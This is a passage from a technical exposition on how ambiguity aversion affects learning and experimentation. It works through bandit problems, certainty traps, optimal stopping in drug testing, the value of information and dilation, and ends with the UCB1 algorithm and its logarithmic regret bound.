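The proof first shows that the learner's beliefs converge. If the learner takes an action infinitely often, it learns that action's outcome distribution, so taking the action again provides no new information. Each action it keeps taking in the long run must therefore be best for a single period under its final belief. A patient learner may experiment longer than an impatient one, but it too ends up at an equilibrium of the one-period problem.

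Certainty traps arise only because what the learner sees depends on what it does. Battigalli and colleagues show that if every action reveals the same information about the environment, the learner converges to an action that is best under the true model. With Ellsberg's urn, showing the learner each ball after the draw would be enough to prevent the trap, because the learner could then bet on red every time and still learn how many balls are yellow.

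### Less experimentation with the same equilibria

An action is ambiguous if the learner's models assign it different outcome distributions. By Proposition 5, if an ambiguity-neutral learner chooses an unambiguous action, an ambiguity-averse learner with the same belief does too.

To see why, suppose the neutral learner chooses an action with a known expected payoff of $r$. Its belief will be the same in the next period, so it will keep choosing that action forever. No plan that starts with an ambiguous action can be worth more to it than $r$ per period. The averse learner also values the known action at $r$, and it values each ambiguous payoff no more highly than the neutral learner does, so such a plan cannot be worth more than $r$ per period to it either.

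Propositions 6 to 8 assume that only one action is ambiguous, as in a bandit problem with one unknown arm and a safe one. The learner then only has to decide how long to keep trying that action. While both learners are trying it, they see the same results and hold the same beliefs, so the averse learner stops no later than the neutral one. Two results follow:

- **Proposition 6:** the averse learner reaches an equilibrium at least as fast as the neutral learner.
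- **Proposition 7:** whenever the averse learner settles on an action that is best under the true model, so does the neutral learner. The averse learner is therefore never more likely to end up with a best action, and it may be less likely.

When only one action is ambiguous, the set of equilibrium actions is the same for all degrees of ambiguity aversion (Proposition 8). Suppose an ambiguity-averse learner keeps choosing the safe action because it is unsure about the ambiguous one. An ambiguity-neutral learner with the same belief might try the ambiguous action. But if the neutral learner were instead certain of the worst model the averse learner considers possible, it would also keep choosing the safe action and would see nothing to contradict its belief. The safe action is therefore an equilibrium action for both learners, although the neutral learner needs a more pessimistic belief to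 keep choosing it.

So the set of equilibria can stay the same while the chance of ending in a bad one rises. In the running example, the safe arm is an equilibrium action for every learner, but when the unknown arm is good, the chance of settling on the safe arm is 6%, 25% or 100%, depending on the priors. These figures are for maxmin learners, but they follow the pattern that Battigalli and colleagues prove for the smooth model.

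The propositions for patient learners only compare a neutral learner with an averse one. Battigalli and colleagues also compare learners with different degrees of aversion, but they prove that result only for learners who ignore the future and therefore have no plans to reverse. They say that their main message also holds under a different updating rule, due to Hanany and Klibanoff, but the article doesn't include a proof.

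### Betting on yellow

The urn example of Battigalli and colleagues shows the size of the effect. It uses the earlier urn, in which one third of the balls are red and the share of yellow balls is equally likely to be two thirds, one third or zero. In each period, the learner bets on red or yellow and learns only whether it has won 1 or nothing. The discount factor is 0.39.

Always betting on red is worth (1/3)/(1 − 0.39) = 0.546, whatever the learner's attitude to ambiguity. The alternative is to bet on yellow once, then stay with yellow after a win or switch to red for good after a loss.

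If yellow makes up two thirds of the urn, the first bet wins with probability 2/3. After a win, the learner wins two thirds of its later bets, but after a loss it switches to red and wins one third. Its average later payoff is therefore 5/9 per period. The average is 1/3 in the other two cases. If yellow makes up one third of the urn, both colours win equally often, and if there are no yellow balls, the learner always loses the first bet and switches to red.

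The model of Battigalli and colleagues applies $\phi$ separately to each period's expected payoff and then adds up the discounted values. The plan is therefore worth

$$V=\phi^{-1}\left(\tfrac13\phi(\tfrac23)+\tfrac13\phi(\tfrac13)+\tfrac13\phi(0)\right)+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\phi^{-1}\left(\tfrac13\phi(\tfrac59)+\tfrac23\phi(\tfrac13)\right).$$

With $\phi(u)=-e^{-\lambda u}$, the values are as follows.

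| Plan and learner | First bet | All later bets | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always red, any learner | 0.3333 | 0.2131 | 0.5464 |
| Try yellow, neutral | 0.3333 | 0.2605 | 0.5938 |
| Try yellow, $\lambda=1$ | 0.2966 | 0.2571 | 0.5537 |
| Try yellow, $\lambda=5$ | 0.1792 | 0.2455 | 0.4247 |

The neutral learner and the mildly averse one try yellow, while the learner with $\lambda=5$ never does. Learners stop trying yellow when $\lambda$ reaches about 1.2. Most of the effect of aversion comes from the first bet. For a neutral learner, betting on yellow first is worth as much as betting on red, and it improves the later bets by 0.047. At $\lambda=5$, the improvement is still 0.032, but the first bet is worth 0.154 less than a bet on red. This learner might still pay someone to tell it what is in the urn, but it can find out only by placing a bet it dislikes.

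If yellow makes up two thirds of the urn, the learner with $\lambda=5$ never finds out, because it always bets on red, and it wins half as often as it could. The other two learners each have a one in three chance of settling on red too. If their first bet on yellow loses, they lower the probability that yellow makes up two thirds of the urn from 1/3 to 1/6 and bet on red from then on.

### A price that the seller never tests

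Battigalli and colleagues also apply their results to a monopolist who doesn't know the demand for its product, a problem that Michael Rothschild introduced in 1974. The seller meets one new customer per period and posts a low or a high price. It knows that a customer will buy at the low price with probability 0.9. At the high price, a customer will buy with probability 0.8 if demand is strong and never if demand is weak. The seller considers strong and weak demand equally likely. Demand is in fact strong, and the high price is more profitable.

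At the low price, customers who would have paid more and customers who would not both buy, so the seller cannot tell them apart. Its sales match its forecasts and give it no reason to change the price.

Suppose that each sale earns a profit of 1 at the low price and 2.5 at the high price. The low price then earns 0.9 per customer on average, and the high price earns 2 if demand is strong and nothing if it is weak. A neutral seller who ignores the future expects 1 from the high price, so it tries that price first. If the first customer buys, the seller knows that demand is strong. If the customer doesn't buy, which happens with probability 0.2 even when demand is strong, the seller lowers its probability of strong demand to 1/6 and returns to the low price for good. An averse seller with $\lambda=1$ values the high price at 0.57, which is less than 0.9, so it never tries the high price.

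This result depends strongly on patience. With the same aversion, one test becomes worthwhile once the discount factor exceeds about 0.49. Even at $\lambda=10$, a discount factor of about 0.92 is enough. A shop with many customers a day would discount very little from one customer to the next, so it would refuse to test for ever only if it had much stronger ambiguity aversion or a lower initial probability of strong demand. The trap is more plausible when each trial takes a long time or the learner gets few chances, as with a crop sown once a year.

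### When the averse learner finds the truth first

The comparison can reverse when more than one action is ambiguous. Battigalli and colleagues give an example with three actions and two equally likely models, one good and one bad. The learner sees only its payoff.

| Action | Payoffs if good (chance 0.9 / 0.1) | Payoffs if bad (chance 0.9 / 0.1) | Average if good / bad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bet aggressively | 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 9 / 1 |
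| Bet conservatively | 5 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 4 |
| Do not bet | 4.2 / 4.2 | 4.2 / 4.2 | 4.2 / 4.2 |

Both learners ignore the future. The neutral learner expects 5 from the aggressive bet and 4.5 from the conservative one, so it bets aggressively. A learner with $\lambda=1$ values the aggressive bet at 1.69 and the conservative one at 4.38, so it bets conservatively.

Suppose the good model is true. The conservative bet pays 5, which is impossible under the bad model, so the averse learner knows the truth after one period and bets aggressively from then on. The neutral learner's first bet pays nothing with probability 0.1. If that happens, the learner gives the good model a probability of only 0.1, stops betting permanently and earns 4.2 per period instead of 9. It also stops if enough losses follow an early run of wins, so its total chance of stopping permanently is 1/9.

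Here the most ambiguous action, the aggressive bet, is less informative than the conservative bet. The gap between its averages is much wider, but its payoffs are noisy, whereas a single conservative bet reveals the true model. Battigalli and colleagues reply that such a mismatch is "unlikely to arise in applications". They conjecture that their results extend to several ambiguous actions as long as more ambiguous actions are also more informative, and they report a proof for learners who ignore the future.

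Their example depends on impatience. After losing the first bet, the neutral learner could switch to the conservative bet. The learner would give up only 0.1 compared with not betting, and would have a one in ten chance of discovering that the good model is true, which would raise every later payoff by 4.8. Switching is worthwhile for any discount factor above about 0.17, and the neutral learner then always escapes the trap.

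Yet the mismatch between ambiguity and informativeness seems less rare than the paper suggests. Ambiguity depends on how far apart the models' average payoffs are, while informativeness depends on that gap relative to the noise. If a learner can try an option on a small scale, the gap and the noise shrink together, so the trial is less ambiguous but just as informative. For example, a farmer can sow a new seed in one corner of a field, and a firm can launch a product in one town.

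In the two-period version of the running example, the maxmin learner with priors from 0.3 to 0.7 refused a full trial because its worst case was 0.91, against 1.00 for the safe arm. If it could put a tenth of the first period's stake on the unknown arm and the rest on the safe one, it would see the same success or failure, and the worst case would rise to about 1.02. It would accept that trial, or any other that put less than a quarter of the first stake on the unknown arm. Small trials don't make this learner better informed than a neutral one, but they keep it from rejecting the unknown arm without ever trying it. The propositions therefore fit best where the learner must take an option at full scale or not at all.

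### Caution that depends on how well the model fits

In the models so far, the learner's attitude to ambiguity never changes. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies a learner who fears that none of its models is correct and becomes more or less worried depending on how well they explain past data. Its criterion is

$$V(a)=\sum_q\mu(q)\,\min_p\left\{E_p[u(a)]+\frac{1}{\Lambda}\,D(p\,\|\,q)\right\}.$$

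This works like multiplier preferences, with $D$ as the relative entropy, except that the opponent distorts the outcome probabilities within each model $q$. The learner averages over the models in the ordinary way, so it is ambiguity-neutral about which model is best but cautious about all of them. A larger $\Lambda$ makes the learner more concerned.

In Lanzani's main case, the concern after $t$ periods is

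$$\Lambda_t=\frac{1}{c\,t}\,\log\frac{\text{likelihood of the data under the best alternative model}}{\text{likelihood of the data under the learner's best model}},$$

where the alternatives come from a broader set that includes the truth, and $c$ is a constant. If one of the learner's models is right about the action it keeps taking, the average misfit goes to zero and so does its concern. If none of them is, some concern remains.

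When a learner's concern about its models depends on how well they fit, its behaviour can cycle. In Lanzani's application, a central bank chooses between a conservative monetary policy and an aggressive one, which accepts more inflation to reduce unemployment. The aggressive policy also makes inflation more variable, which the bank's models leave out. Under the conservative policy, the models fit well, so the bank's concern fades until the aggressive policy looks better. Once the bank switches, the models fit poorly, concern rises, and the bank returns to the conservative policy. Lanzani proves that if $c$ is small enough, so that misfit raises concern sharply, the bank never settles on either policy. It spends more time on the aggressive policy when the trade-off between inflation and unemployment is larger.

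The bank avoids a permanent trap because a long spell of the conservative policy restores its trust in its models. The same mechanism can free a learner from a certainty trap. The learner's models describe the safe action correctly, so its concern about them fades as it keeps taking that action, and it behaves more and more like an ambiguity-neutral learner with the same belief. It stays in the trap only if that neutral learner would stay too.

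Suppose the monopolist ignores the future and starts with a concern of 1 because its models have failed in the past. With the profits used above, it values the low price at 0.84 and the high price at 0.66, so it charges the low price. Nine in ten customers buy, as it predicted, and its average misfit falls. Once its concern drops below about 0.4, it prefers the high price and tries it. With probability 0.8, the first customer buys and the monopolist learns that demand is strong. The chance that it is trapped permanently therefore falls from certainty to about one in five.

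The mechanism can't help a learner whose belief alone keeps it on the safe action. In one of Lanzani's examples, a safe action pays 0, and a risky one costs 0.1 and then pays 1 or −1. The learner thinks the chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, so it expects −0.1 from the risky action. The true chance is 0.9, which gives an average payoff of 0.7, but a learner who ignores the future chooses the safe action at any level of concern about its models, and learns nothing from it. Lanzani notes that an impatient learner with no such concern would fail too, and that the loss disappears as patience increases.

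## When ambiguity aversion leads to more learning

Experiments reduce ambiguity, so a learner that dislikes ambiguity might experiment more. Battigalli and colleagues raise this objection to their own results. They reply that a learner in a bandit problem can get information about an arm only by playing it, which an ambiguity-averse learner dislikes doing. The objection is stronger where a learner can buy the answer or gather evidence before it has to choose.

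### Paying to be told

In Anderson's (2012) model, ambiguity-averse agents have lower Gittins indexes than ambiguity-neutral ones, so a smaller safe payoff is enough to draw them away from an unknown arm. But they would pay more than neutral agents to be told the arm's true mean. His doctoral thesis, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2001), defines ambiguity aversion as a distaste for variance in the distribution from which the arms' means are drawn. His laboratory subjects departed from the optimum in both predicted directions.

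These agents' high willingness to pay for information suggests that they understand its value, and that their index is low because they dislike the way a bandit problem makes them obtain it. Battigalli and colleagues point out that Anderson implicitly lets the agent commit to a strategy at the start, whereas their learner cannot, but both theories predict a low index.

They also say that an ambiguity-averse learner is "typically" willing to pay more to remove uncertainty about the true model. The running example shows why "typically" is needed. Suppose there is only one period, and the learner can pay to find out whether the unknown arm is good before choosing. The table gives the most each learner would pay if all of them think the arm is equally likely to be good or bad.

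| Learner | Safe arm pays 0.5 | Safe arm pays 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Smooth, $\lambda=1$ | 0.139 | 0.063 |
| Smooth, $\lambda=5$ | 0.098 | 0.094 |

When the safe arm yields 0.3, all three learners would take the unknown arm if they had no information, and would average 0.8 in the good case and 0.2 in the bad one. If they knew the truth, they would take the safe arm in the bad case and get 0.3 instead. The information improves only the bad case, which narrows the gap between the two, so an averse learner values it more than a neutral one does.

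When the safe arm pays 0.5, an ambiguity-averse learner without information takes it and faces no ambiguity. Information helps only if the ambiguous arm turns out to be good, and it replaces a known payoff of 0.5 with either 0.8 or 0.5. An averse learner values that prospect less than a neutral one does. Willingness to pay for information can even rise and then fall as aversion grows. With a safe payoff of 0.3, it rises to 0.094 at $\lambda=5$ but is only 0.069 at $\lambda=10$, because a learner that averse would take the safe arm without information.

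Search problems follow the same pattern. In Weitzman's box problem, suppose a searcher has 10 in hand and can pay 1 to open a box that may contain 14. Opening it is worthwhile if the chance of finding 14 is at least 0.25. An ambiguity-neutral searcher who puts the chance at 0.5 opens the box, but a maxmin searcher who thinks the chance could be as low as 0.2 keeps the 10.

Now suppose that the reward in hand is only 1.80 and that the searcher may also take the box without looking inside. The neutral searcher values the unopened box at 7 and opening it first at 6.90, so it takes the box unopened. A maxmin searcher with a range from 0.3 to 0.7 values the unopened box at 4.20 and opening it first at 4.46, so it looks inside first. The ambiguity-averse searcher gathers more information here because its best choice without information has an ambiguous payoff.

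Opening the box costs 1 whatever it contains. In a bandit problem, however, trying the unknown arm costs 0.3 on average if the arm is bad and earns an extra 0.3 if it is good, so the cost of the information is itself ambiguous.

### Testing before an irreversible decision

A learner can also buy evidence gradually at a known price. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2024) study this case with a maxmin learner in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*. Their model is a version of the statistician Abraham Wald's problem from the 1940s of how long to collect evidence before taking a final action.

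A company must either develop a new drug or drop it, and cannot reverse the decision. Until it decides, it can run tests at a cost of $c$ per unit of time. During testing, conclusive proof that the drug works arrives at a constant rate $\lambda$ if it does work, and never arrives otherwise. The company develops the drug as soon as it has proof, so the only difficult question is how long to keep testing without proof.

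For a neutral company, the probability $p$ that the drug works falls while the tests produce nothing:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\lambda p(1-p).$$

The logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, therefore falls at the constant rate $\lambda$. Auster and colleagues show that the company should drop the drug when $p$ reaches

$$p_{\text{drop}}=\frac{c}{\lambda\,(u_1-u_0)},$$

where $u_1$ is the utility of developing a drug that works and $u_0$ is the utility of dropping one. At this belief, the cost of testing for another moment equals the chance of finding proof in that moment times the gain from having it.

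Suppose the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, with $\lambda=1$ and $c=0.1$. If the drug works, proof then takes one unit of time on average to arrive. A neutral company drops the drug when $p$ falls to 0.1, which takes $\log 9\approx 2.20$ units of time starting from $p=0.5$.

The maxmin company has priors from 0.3 to 0.7 and updates each of them by Bayes' rule. One plan is to test for a time $T$ and drop the drug if no proof has arrived. If the drug doesn't work, the plan is worth $1-0.1T$, because the company makes the right decision but pays for the full length of the tests. If the drug works, the plan is worth $0.9(1-e^{-T})$, because proof arrives in time with probability $1-e^{-T}$ and the average length of the tests is also $1-e^{-T}$.

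At $T=2.10$, both values are 0.79, so the plan is worth 0.79 under every prior. A longer plan is worth less than this if the drug doesn't work, and a shorter one is worth less if it does. If the company could commit at the start, it would choose this plan and stop slightly earlier than the neutral company would.

### Why the company keeps testing

The company's view changes if it reaches time 2.10 without proof. By then its range of probabilities has fallen to between 0.05 and 0.22. Dropping the drug is worth 0.78 in the worst case, where the probability is 0.22. Testing for up to 0.94 more units of time is worth 0.83 in the worst case, not counting what the company has already spent. It therefore keeps testing, and drops the drug only when the highest probability in its range falls to 0.1, at time 3.04. The neutral company would have stopped at 2.20.

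At the outset, the company risked running long, useless tests on a drug that doesn't work, or dropping a drug that does. The chance of early proof offset the second risk, since the tests would probably have identified a working drug in time. Once the tests have failed, that chance is gone, but the company still risks dropping a drug that works. In Ellsberg's urn, learning that a ball is not yellow removes a hedge in much the same way.

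Auster and colleagues describe this as a switch in the worst-case belief. Early in a long search, the worst case is the lowest probability that the drug works, because the company would be paying to test a useless drug. Late in the search, it is the highest, because the company might be about to drop a good drug. The company then tests until time 3.04, exactly as a neutral company that started from $p=0.7$ would. The extra learning is therefore relative to a neutral company with a prior in the middle of the range.

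Auster and colleagues suggest that ambiguity aversion might help explain the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with a project because one has already invested in it. The company in their model persists because it can't rule out that the drug works and that it has been unlucky. Its past spending doesn't influence the decision, though to an outsider it would look as if it did.

### Why it may also stop too soon

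A sophisticated company foresees that it will test until time 3.04. At the start, it values that plan at only 0.696 if the drug doesn't work and 0.857 if it does, or 0.744 under the worst prior. It would prefer to stop at 2.10, but it knows that it won't. It can avoid the last part of the testing only by dropping the drug before the switch.

Suppose the company has reached time 0.62 without proof, when its probabilities range from 0.19 to 0.56. If it plans to test until 3.04, the worst case is the lowest probability, where continuing is worth 0.77 and dropping the drug is worth 0.81. But if it plans to drop the drug, the worst case is the highest probability, where dropping is worth only 0.44 and continuing is worth more.

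The company resolves this by randomizing, dropping the drug with a small probability in each short interval and otherwise continuing. Auster and colleagues calculate the rate of dropping that makes the company's prospects equally good whether or not the drug works. With the numbers used here, it is between 0.21 and 0.24 per unit of time.

Their solution divides the possible ranges of beliefs into five regions. The odds at the top of the company's range are always about 5.4 times the odds at the bottom, so the highest probability identifies the whole range. The times below are for a company that starts with priors from 0.3 to 0.7 and finds no proof.

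| Highest probability that the drug works | Time | Worst-case belief | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 or more | Not reached | Lowest | Develops the drug at once |
| 0.63 to 0.96 | 0 to 0.30 | Lowest | Tests |
| 0.48 to 0.63 | 0.30 to 0.94 | In between | Tests, but drops the drug at random |
| 0.10 to 0.48 | 0.94 to 3.04 | Highest | Tests |
| 0.10 or less | From 3.04 | Highest | Drops the drug |

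If the drug doesn't work, the company has about a 14% chance of dropping it before time 0.94 and an 86% chance of testing it until 3.04, whereas the neutral company always stops at 2.20. If half of all such drugs work, the company tests for 1.80 units of time on average, compared with 1.54 for the neutral company. Stopping at random raises the value of the search under the worst initial prior only from 0.744 to 0.749, while a binding commitment would raise it to 0.790.

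With less ambiguity, the company does not stop at random. If its priors range from 0.4 to 0.6, it tests until time 2.60, which is longer than the neutral company. In this example, random stopping appears once the range is wider than about 0.35 to 0.65, and it becomes more important as the range grows. In the extreme case, where the company considers every probability from 0 to 1 possible, failed tests never change its range, and it drops the drug at a constant rate of 0.316 per unit of time for as long as it continues.

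More ambiguity also makes the company's testing depend less on the true probability that the drug works. A neutral company that knows only 5% of such drugs work would drop the drug without a test, but the company that considers every probability possible would test for about three units of time on average. Auster and colleagues prove that, when the set of priors is centred on the true probability, more ambiguity lengthens testing on average if that probability is low and can shorten testing if the probability is high.

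### How general the pattern is

The long search and the early stopping depend on different assumptions. A naive company, which follows its currently preferred plan without foreseeing that it will change its mind, also tests until 3.04 but never stops early. A company stops early only if it predicts its own behaviour and cannot commit to a plan.

Randomizing protects the company only if the imagined opponent has to choose a prior before the coin lands. Auster and colleagues find that if the opponent can choose afterwards, a company facing enough ambiguity still stops early, but does so with certainty at a single point. If it somehow got past that point, it would start testing again.

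Both patterns hold when evidence accumulates gradually instead of arriving as a single proof. The learner may then end up at either final action, and when it is close to one, it foresees that it might drift back and search too long for the other. This makes further search less attractive, so it stops somewhat before the most reluctant Bayesian in its set would. Both patterns also hold when the learner can look for proof of either state. It may then divide its attention between the two kinds of proof until it finds one, even where no Bayesian would do so.

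The evidence from people is limited. Auster and colleagues cite a 2016 survey by Barkley-Levenson and Fox in which more indecisive people also tended to be more impulsive. Auster and colleagues' model predicts that one cause can produce both traits, but the correlation could have many other explanations.

### The effect of a safe alternative

The long search depends on what happens when the company gives up. Dropping the drug is an ambiguous choice, since it is worth 1 if the drug doesn't work and 0 if it does. Suppose the company could instead sell the drug to another firm for a sure 0.5.

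Whatever plan the company follows, it is then never worse off if the drug works. The lowest probability that the drug works is therefore always the worst case, so the worst-case belief never switches. Auster and colleagues note that an ambiguity-averse learner then behaves exactly like a Bayesian with the least favourable prior, as in the running example with its safe arm.

Proof is now worth only 0.5 more than giving up, so a neutral company stops when $p$ reaches 0.2. It starts from $p=0.5$ and tests for 1.39 units of time. The maxmin company stops when its lowest probability reaches 0.2, which takes 0.54 units. The tests, their price and the priors are the same as before, but ambiguity now shortens the search by more than half.

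An irreversible decision therefore makes an ambiguity-averse learner search longer only if the learner has no safe option. A patient who must choose between two treatments, each harmful under a different diagnosis, may want test after test. If a third treatment had a known, moderate effect under both diagnoses, the same patient might take it and skip the tests.

### A learner that never changes its plan

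*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2019) studies similar decisions with a rectangular set of priors. The learner therefore never departs from its plan, and the early random stopping does not occur.

In their main example, one urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls. The other is biased by a known amount in an unknown direction, so its share of red balls is either $\frac12+\alpha$ or $\frac12-\alpha$. The probability of a bias towards red ranges from $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ to $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. The learner can observe a noisy signal of the bias at a cost per unit of time, then bet on a colour from either urn.

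If $\varepsilon$ is below a cutoff, the learner watches the signal, and it watches for longer as $\varepsilon$ increases. Above the cutoff, it does not watch the signal at all and bets on the urn with the known composition. With the values that Epstein and Ji use ($\alpha=1/8$, a cost of 0.01 and noise of size 1), the cutoff is 0.0488, so a learner watches the signal if its probabilities run from 0.48 to 0.52 but not if they run from 0.475 to 0.525.

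The increase in learning below the cutoff is tiny in this example. If the signal has no drift in either direction, their formulas give an average watching time of 0.607 for a neutral learner and at most 0.611 for any ambiguity-averse one. The averse learner needs slightly more evidence before it will bet on the ambiguous urn, but the opportunity to learn is worth less to it. For a bet that pays 1, that value falls from 0.0061 for the neutral learner to 0.0011 at $\varepsilon=0.04$ and to zero at the cutoff.

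Epstein and Ji explain this by the learner's pessimism about the signal. When the evidence so far favours red, the learner predicts the next piece of evidence using the prior that most favours blue, and does the reverse when the evidence favours blue. The learner therefore expects new evidence to keep contradicting earlier evidence, so that the question takes a long time to settle. None of the initial priors yields both predictions, but a rectangular set must include a prior that combines them.

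A learner that does watch the signal always ends up betting on the ambiguous urn. The learner is certain that the urn is biased one way or the other, so an inconclusive signal leaves its beliefs roughly as they were at the start, and it has the same reason to keep watching as it had to begin. Epstein and Ji conjecture that this would change if the learner thought the urn might be unbiased.

Their second example has no safe option. A statistician must accept one of two hypotheses and can pay for more data first. If every Bayesian with a prior in the statistician's set would stop and accept the same hypothesis, the statistician should do so too. But when the two kinds of error are equally bad, the statistician may stop even though all of those Bayesians would continue. Each Bayesian uses their own prediction of how informative the next data will be, while the statistician uses the prediction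 under which the data are least informative. The drug company, by contrast, kept testing until every Bayesian with a prior in its set would have stopped.

The two papers also differ in purpose. Epstein and Ji want to advise a decision maker, and they see no reason to recommend a criterion that leads people to make plans, abandon them and then act strategically against their future selves. Auster and colleagues want to know how someone who follows such a criterion would behave. Consistency seems a reasonable demand on a statistician who designs a procedure in advance, but it is less convincing as a description of how people behave.

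### Free information from an expert

Extra information can make a learner less willing to experiment, even when the information is free. Pourbabaee adds an expert to his continuous-time bandit problem. The expert provides unambiguous but noisy information about the ambiguous arm, whichever arm the learner is using. The learner then needs a higher probability that the ambiguous arm is good before using it, which Pourbabaee interprets as greater conservatism.

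The two-period version of the running example shows how this can happen. Without an expert, a neutral learner tries the unknown arm first if the probability that it is good is above 0.4, because the play may reveal something useful. If an expert will reveal the arm's type after the first period whatever the learner does, the first play adds no useful information. The learner then tries the arm only if its expected payoff is at least that of the safe arm, which requires a probability of at least 0.5.

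Ambiguity aversion does not contribute to this increase. The same two thresholds apply to a maxmin learner's lowest prior. A learner with priors from 0.42 to 0.58 would try the arm if there were no expert, but would wait if there were one. It experiments less because the expert's advice replaces the experiment, and it is better off because its worst-case value over the two periods rises from 1.018 to 1.126. It also avoids the certainty trap, because it learns about the arm while playing the safe one.

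Pourbabaee finds that an expert helps most when the learner would otherwise use the ambiguous arm without strong evidence in its favour, and suggests that this is the best time to seek advice. In the two-period example, the benefit peaks at 0.12 when the probability is 0.4, where a learner without an expert would be just willing to try the arm. A learner who is nearly sure that the arm is bad gains little because it expects the expert to confirm this.

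### When free information is unwelcome

An ambiguity-averse learner may even refuse free information. This can happen through dilation, in which a piece of news widens the learner's range of probabilities whatever the news is.

Suppose a machine shows a red or a blue light, with equal probability, and then pays either 1 or nothing. It always pays after one colour and never after the other, but the learner has no idea which is which. Before the light comes on, every prior gives the machine a one-half chance of paying. After it comes on, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever colour it is.

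Before seeing the light, a learner offered the machine or a sure 0.4 chooses the machine, because it is worth 0.5 under every prior. After seeing either colour, a maxmin learner with full Bayesian updating values the machine at 0 and takes the sure 0.4. It can foresee this, so it would pay up to 0.1 to avoid seeing the light. A smooth learner that thinks the two meanings equally likely, with $\lambda=1$, would also rather not see the light, because it values the machine at only 0.38 after either colour.

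An ambiguity-neutral learner never has this problem. At worst it can ignore the light, and it has no reason to change its mind after seeing an uninformative colour. The averse learner could also ignore the light if it were able to commit to doing so, but without that commitment it would react to the colour, and it wants to avoid that reaction.

A rectangular set of priors removes the problem, but the solution is unsatisfying because the learner loses its knowledge that the machine pays half the time. As with the earlier arm that showed a coloured light, the learner values the machine at 0 from the start, and it takes the sure 0.4 whether or not it sees the light.

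Auster and colleagues acknowledge that critics of full Bayesian updating object to cases in which "all news is bad news". This dilation does not occur in their model, because proof that the drug works is always good news and leaves no ambiguity. Their result about long searches therefore doesn't depend on the rule's most controversial consequence, although it does depend on the learner changing their mind.

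### What decides the direction

The effect of ambiguity aversion on learning depends on how the learner gets information and what it can do without it.

| Condition | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Can the learner buy information separately, at a known price? | It must take the ambiguous action to learn, so with one unknown arm and a safe one it gives up sooner than a neutral learner with the same prior. | It pays more than a neutral learner if both would otherwise choose the ambiguous option, and less if it would otherwise choose a safe one that a neutral learner likes at least as well. |
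| Does the safe action also inform? | Trying the ambiguous action is the only way to learn, and the learner may never find out that it is better. | The learner has less reason to try the ambiguous action but can still learn about it. |
| Is the final choice irreversible, with no safe option? | With a safe option, ambiguity can shorten the search or prevent it. | The learner can search longer than a neutral one with a middle prior. If ambiguity is large and it cannot commit, it may also stop very early. |
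| Can news widen the range of beliefs whatever it turns out to be? | Free information does no harm through dilation. | A learner who cannot commit to ignoring the news may pay to avoid it. |

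## How optimistic algorithms explore

An ambiguity-averse learner assigns a lower value to an unfamiliar arm, while many bandit algorithms designed by statisticians and computer scientists assign it a higher one. These algorithms follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting as if each arm were as good as the data plausibly allow. Their designers usually judge them by their undiscounted regret over many plays.

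### The UCB1 rule

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced an algorithm called UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound", for arms whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It needs no prior. The learner plays each arm once and then repeats four steps:

1. Estimate each arm's mean by its average payoff so far, $\bar x$.
2. Add a bonus that depends on the total number of plays so far, $t$, and the number of plays of that arm, $n$.
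3. Choose the arm with the highest sum.
4. Update that arm's average and both counts.

The sum in the third step is the arm's index:

$$\bar x+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}.$$

The bonus is large enough that, for any given $n$, the probability that the arm's true mean exceeds the index is at most $t^{-4}$. An arm's bonus shrinks as the learner plays that arm and grows slowly while the learner plays others, since $\ln t$ then rises while $n$ stays fixed. As a result, the learner never permanently stops playing any arm.

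### A familiar arm and a new one

Suppose a learner has played 104 times. A familiar arm has succeeded in 50 of 100 trials, and a new arm in 1 of 4.

| Arm | Trials | Average | Bonus | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar | 100 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| New | 4 | 0.25 | 1.52 | −1.27 | 1.77 |

The optimist tries the new arm. Its upper bound of 1.77 is above the maximum possible payoff of 1, so the four trials have ruled nothing out. A pessimist subtracts the bonus and plays the arm with the highest lower bound, so it stays with the familiar arm. It would do so even if all four trials of the new arm had succeeded, because the new arm's lower bound would still be −0.52.

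Suppose the true means are 0.5 for the familiar arm and 0.8 for the new one. The pessimist never learns that the new arm is better, because each further play of the familiar arm narrows that arm's interval and widens the new arm's. Even if the familiar arm failed every time from then on, its lower bound would stay above −0.31, so the pessimist would never switch. It loses an average of 0.3 per round as a result. The new arm's average soon rises for the optimist, which keeps playing that arm until around round 2,000, when the familiar arm's bonus has grown enough for the optimist to check it again.

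If the new arm's true mean is 0.2 instead, trying it is a mistake. After about 23 more trials, its upper bound falls below the familiar arm's, and the optimistic algorithm switches back. Those trials earn about 7 less in total reward than the familiar arm would have, and occasional later checks will add a little to the loss.

A learner that is too optimistic about an arm plays it, and the payoffs correct the estimate. But a learner that is too pessimistic about an arm avoids it, so it never sees the payoffs that would correct its mistake. This pessimistic learner has no prior or utility function, but it is in much the same position as a learner in a certainty trap.

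### Why regret grows only logarithmically

Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best arm's true mean and that of a worse arm. If a UCB1 learner plays the worse arm, that arm's index must be at least as high as the best arm's. Auer and colleagues point out that this requires at least one of three things:

- the best arm's average is below its true mean by at least its bonus;
- the worse arm's average is above its true mean by at least its bonus;
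- the worse arm's bonus is more than $\Delta/2$.

The first two are so unlikely that, summed over all rounds, they add fewer than 4.3 expected plays of the worse arm. The third is impossible once the learner has played the worse arm $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ times, where $T$ is the total number of rounds. The expected number of plays of the worse arm is therefore at most

$$\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^2}+1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

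With $\Delta=0.3$ and 10,000 rounds, this bound allows at most 823 plays of the worse arm and a regret of 247. The pessimist's regret over the same number of rounds is about 3,000.

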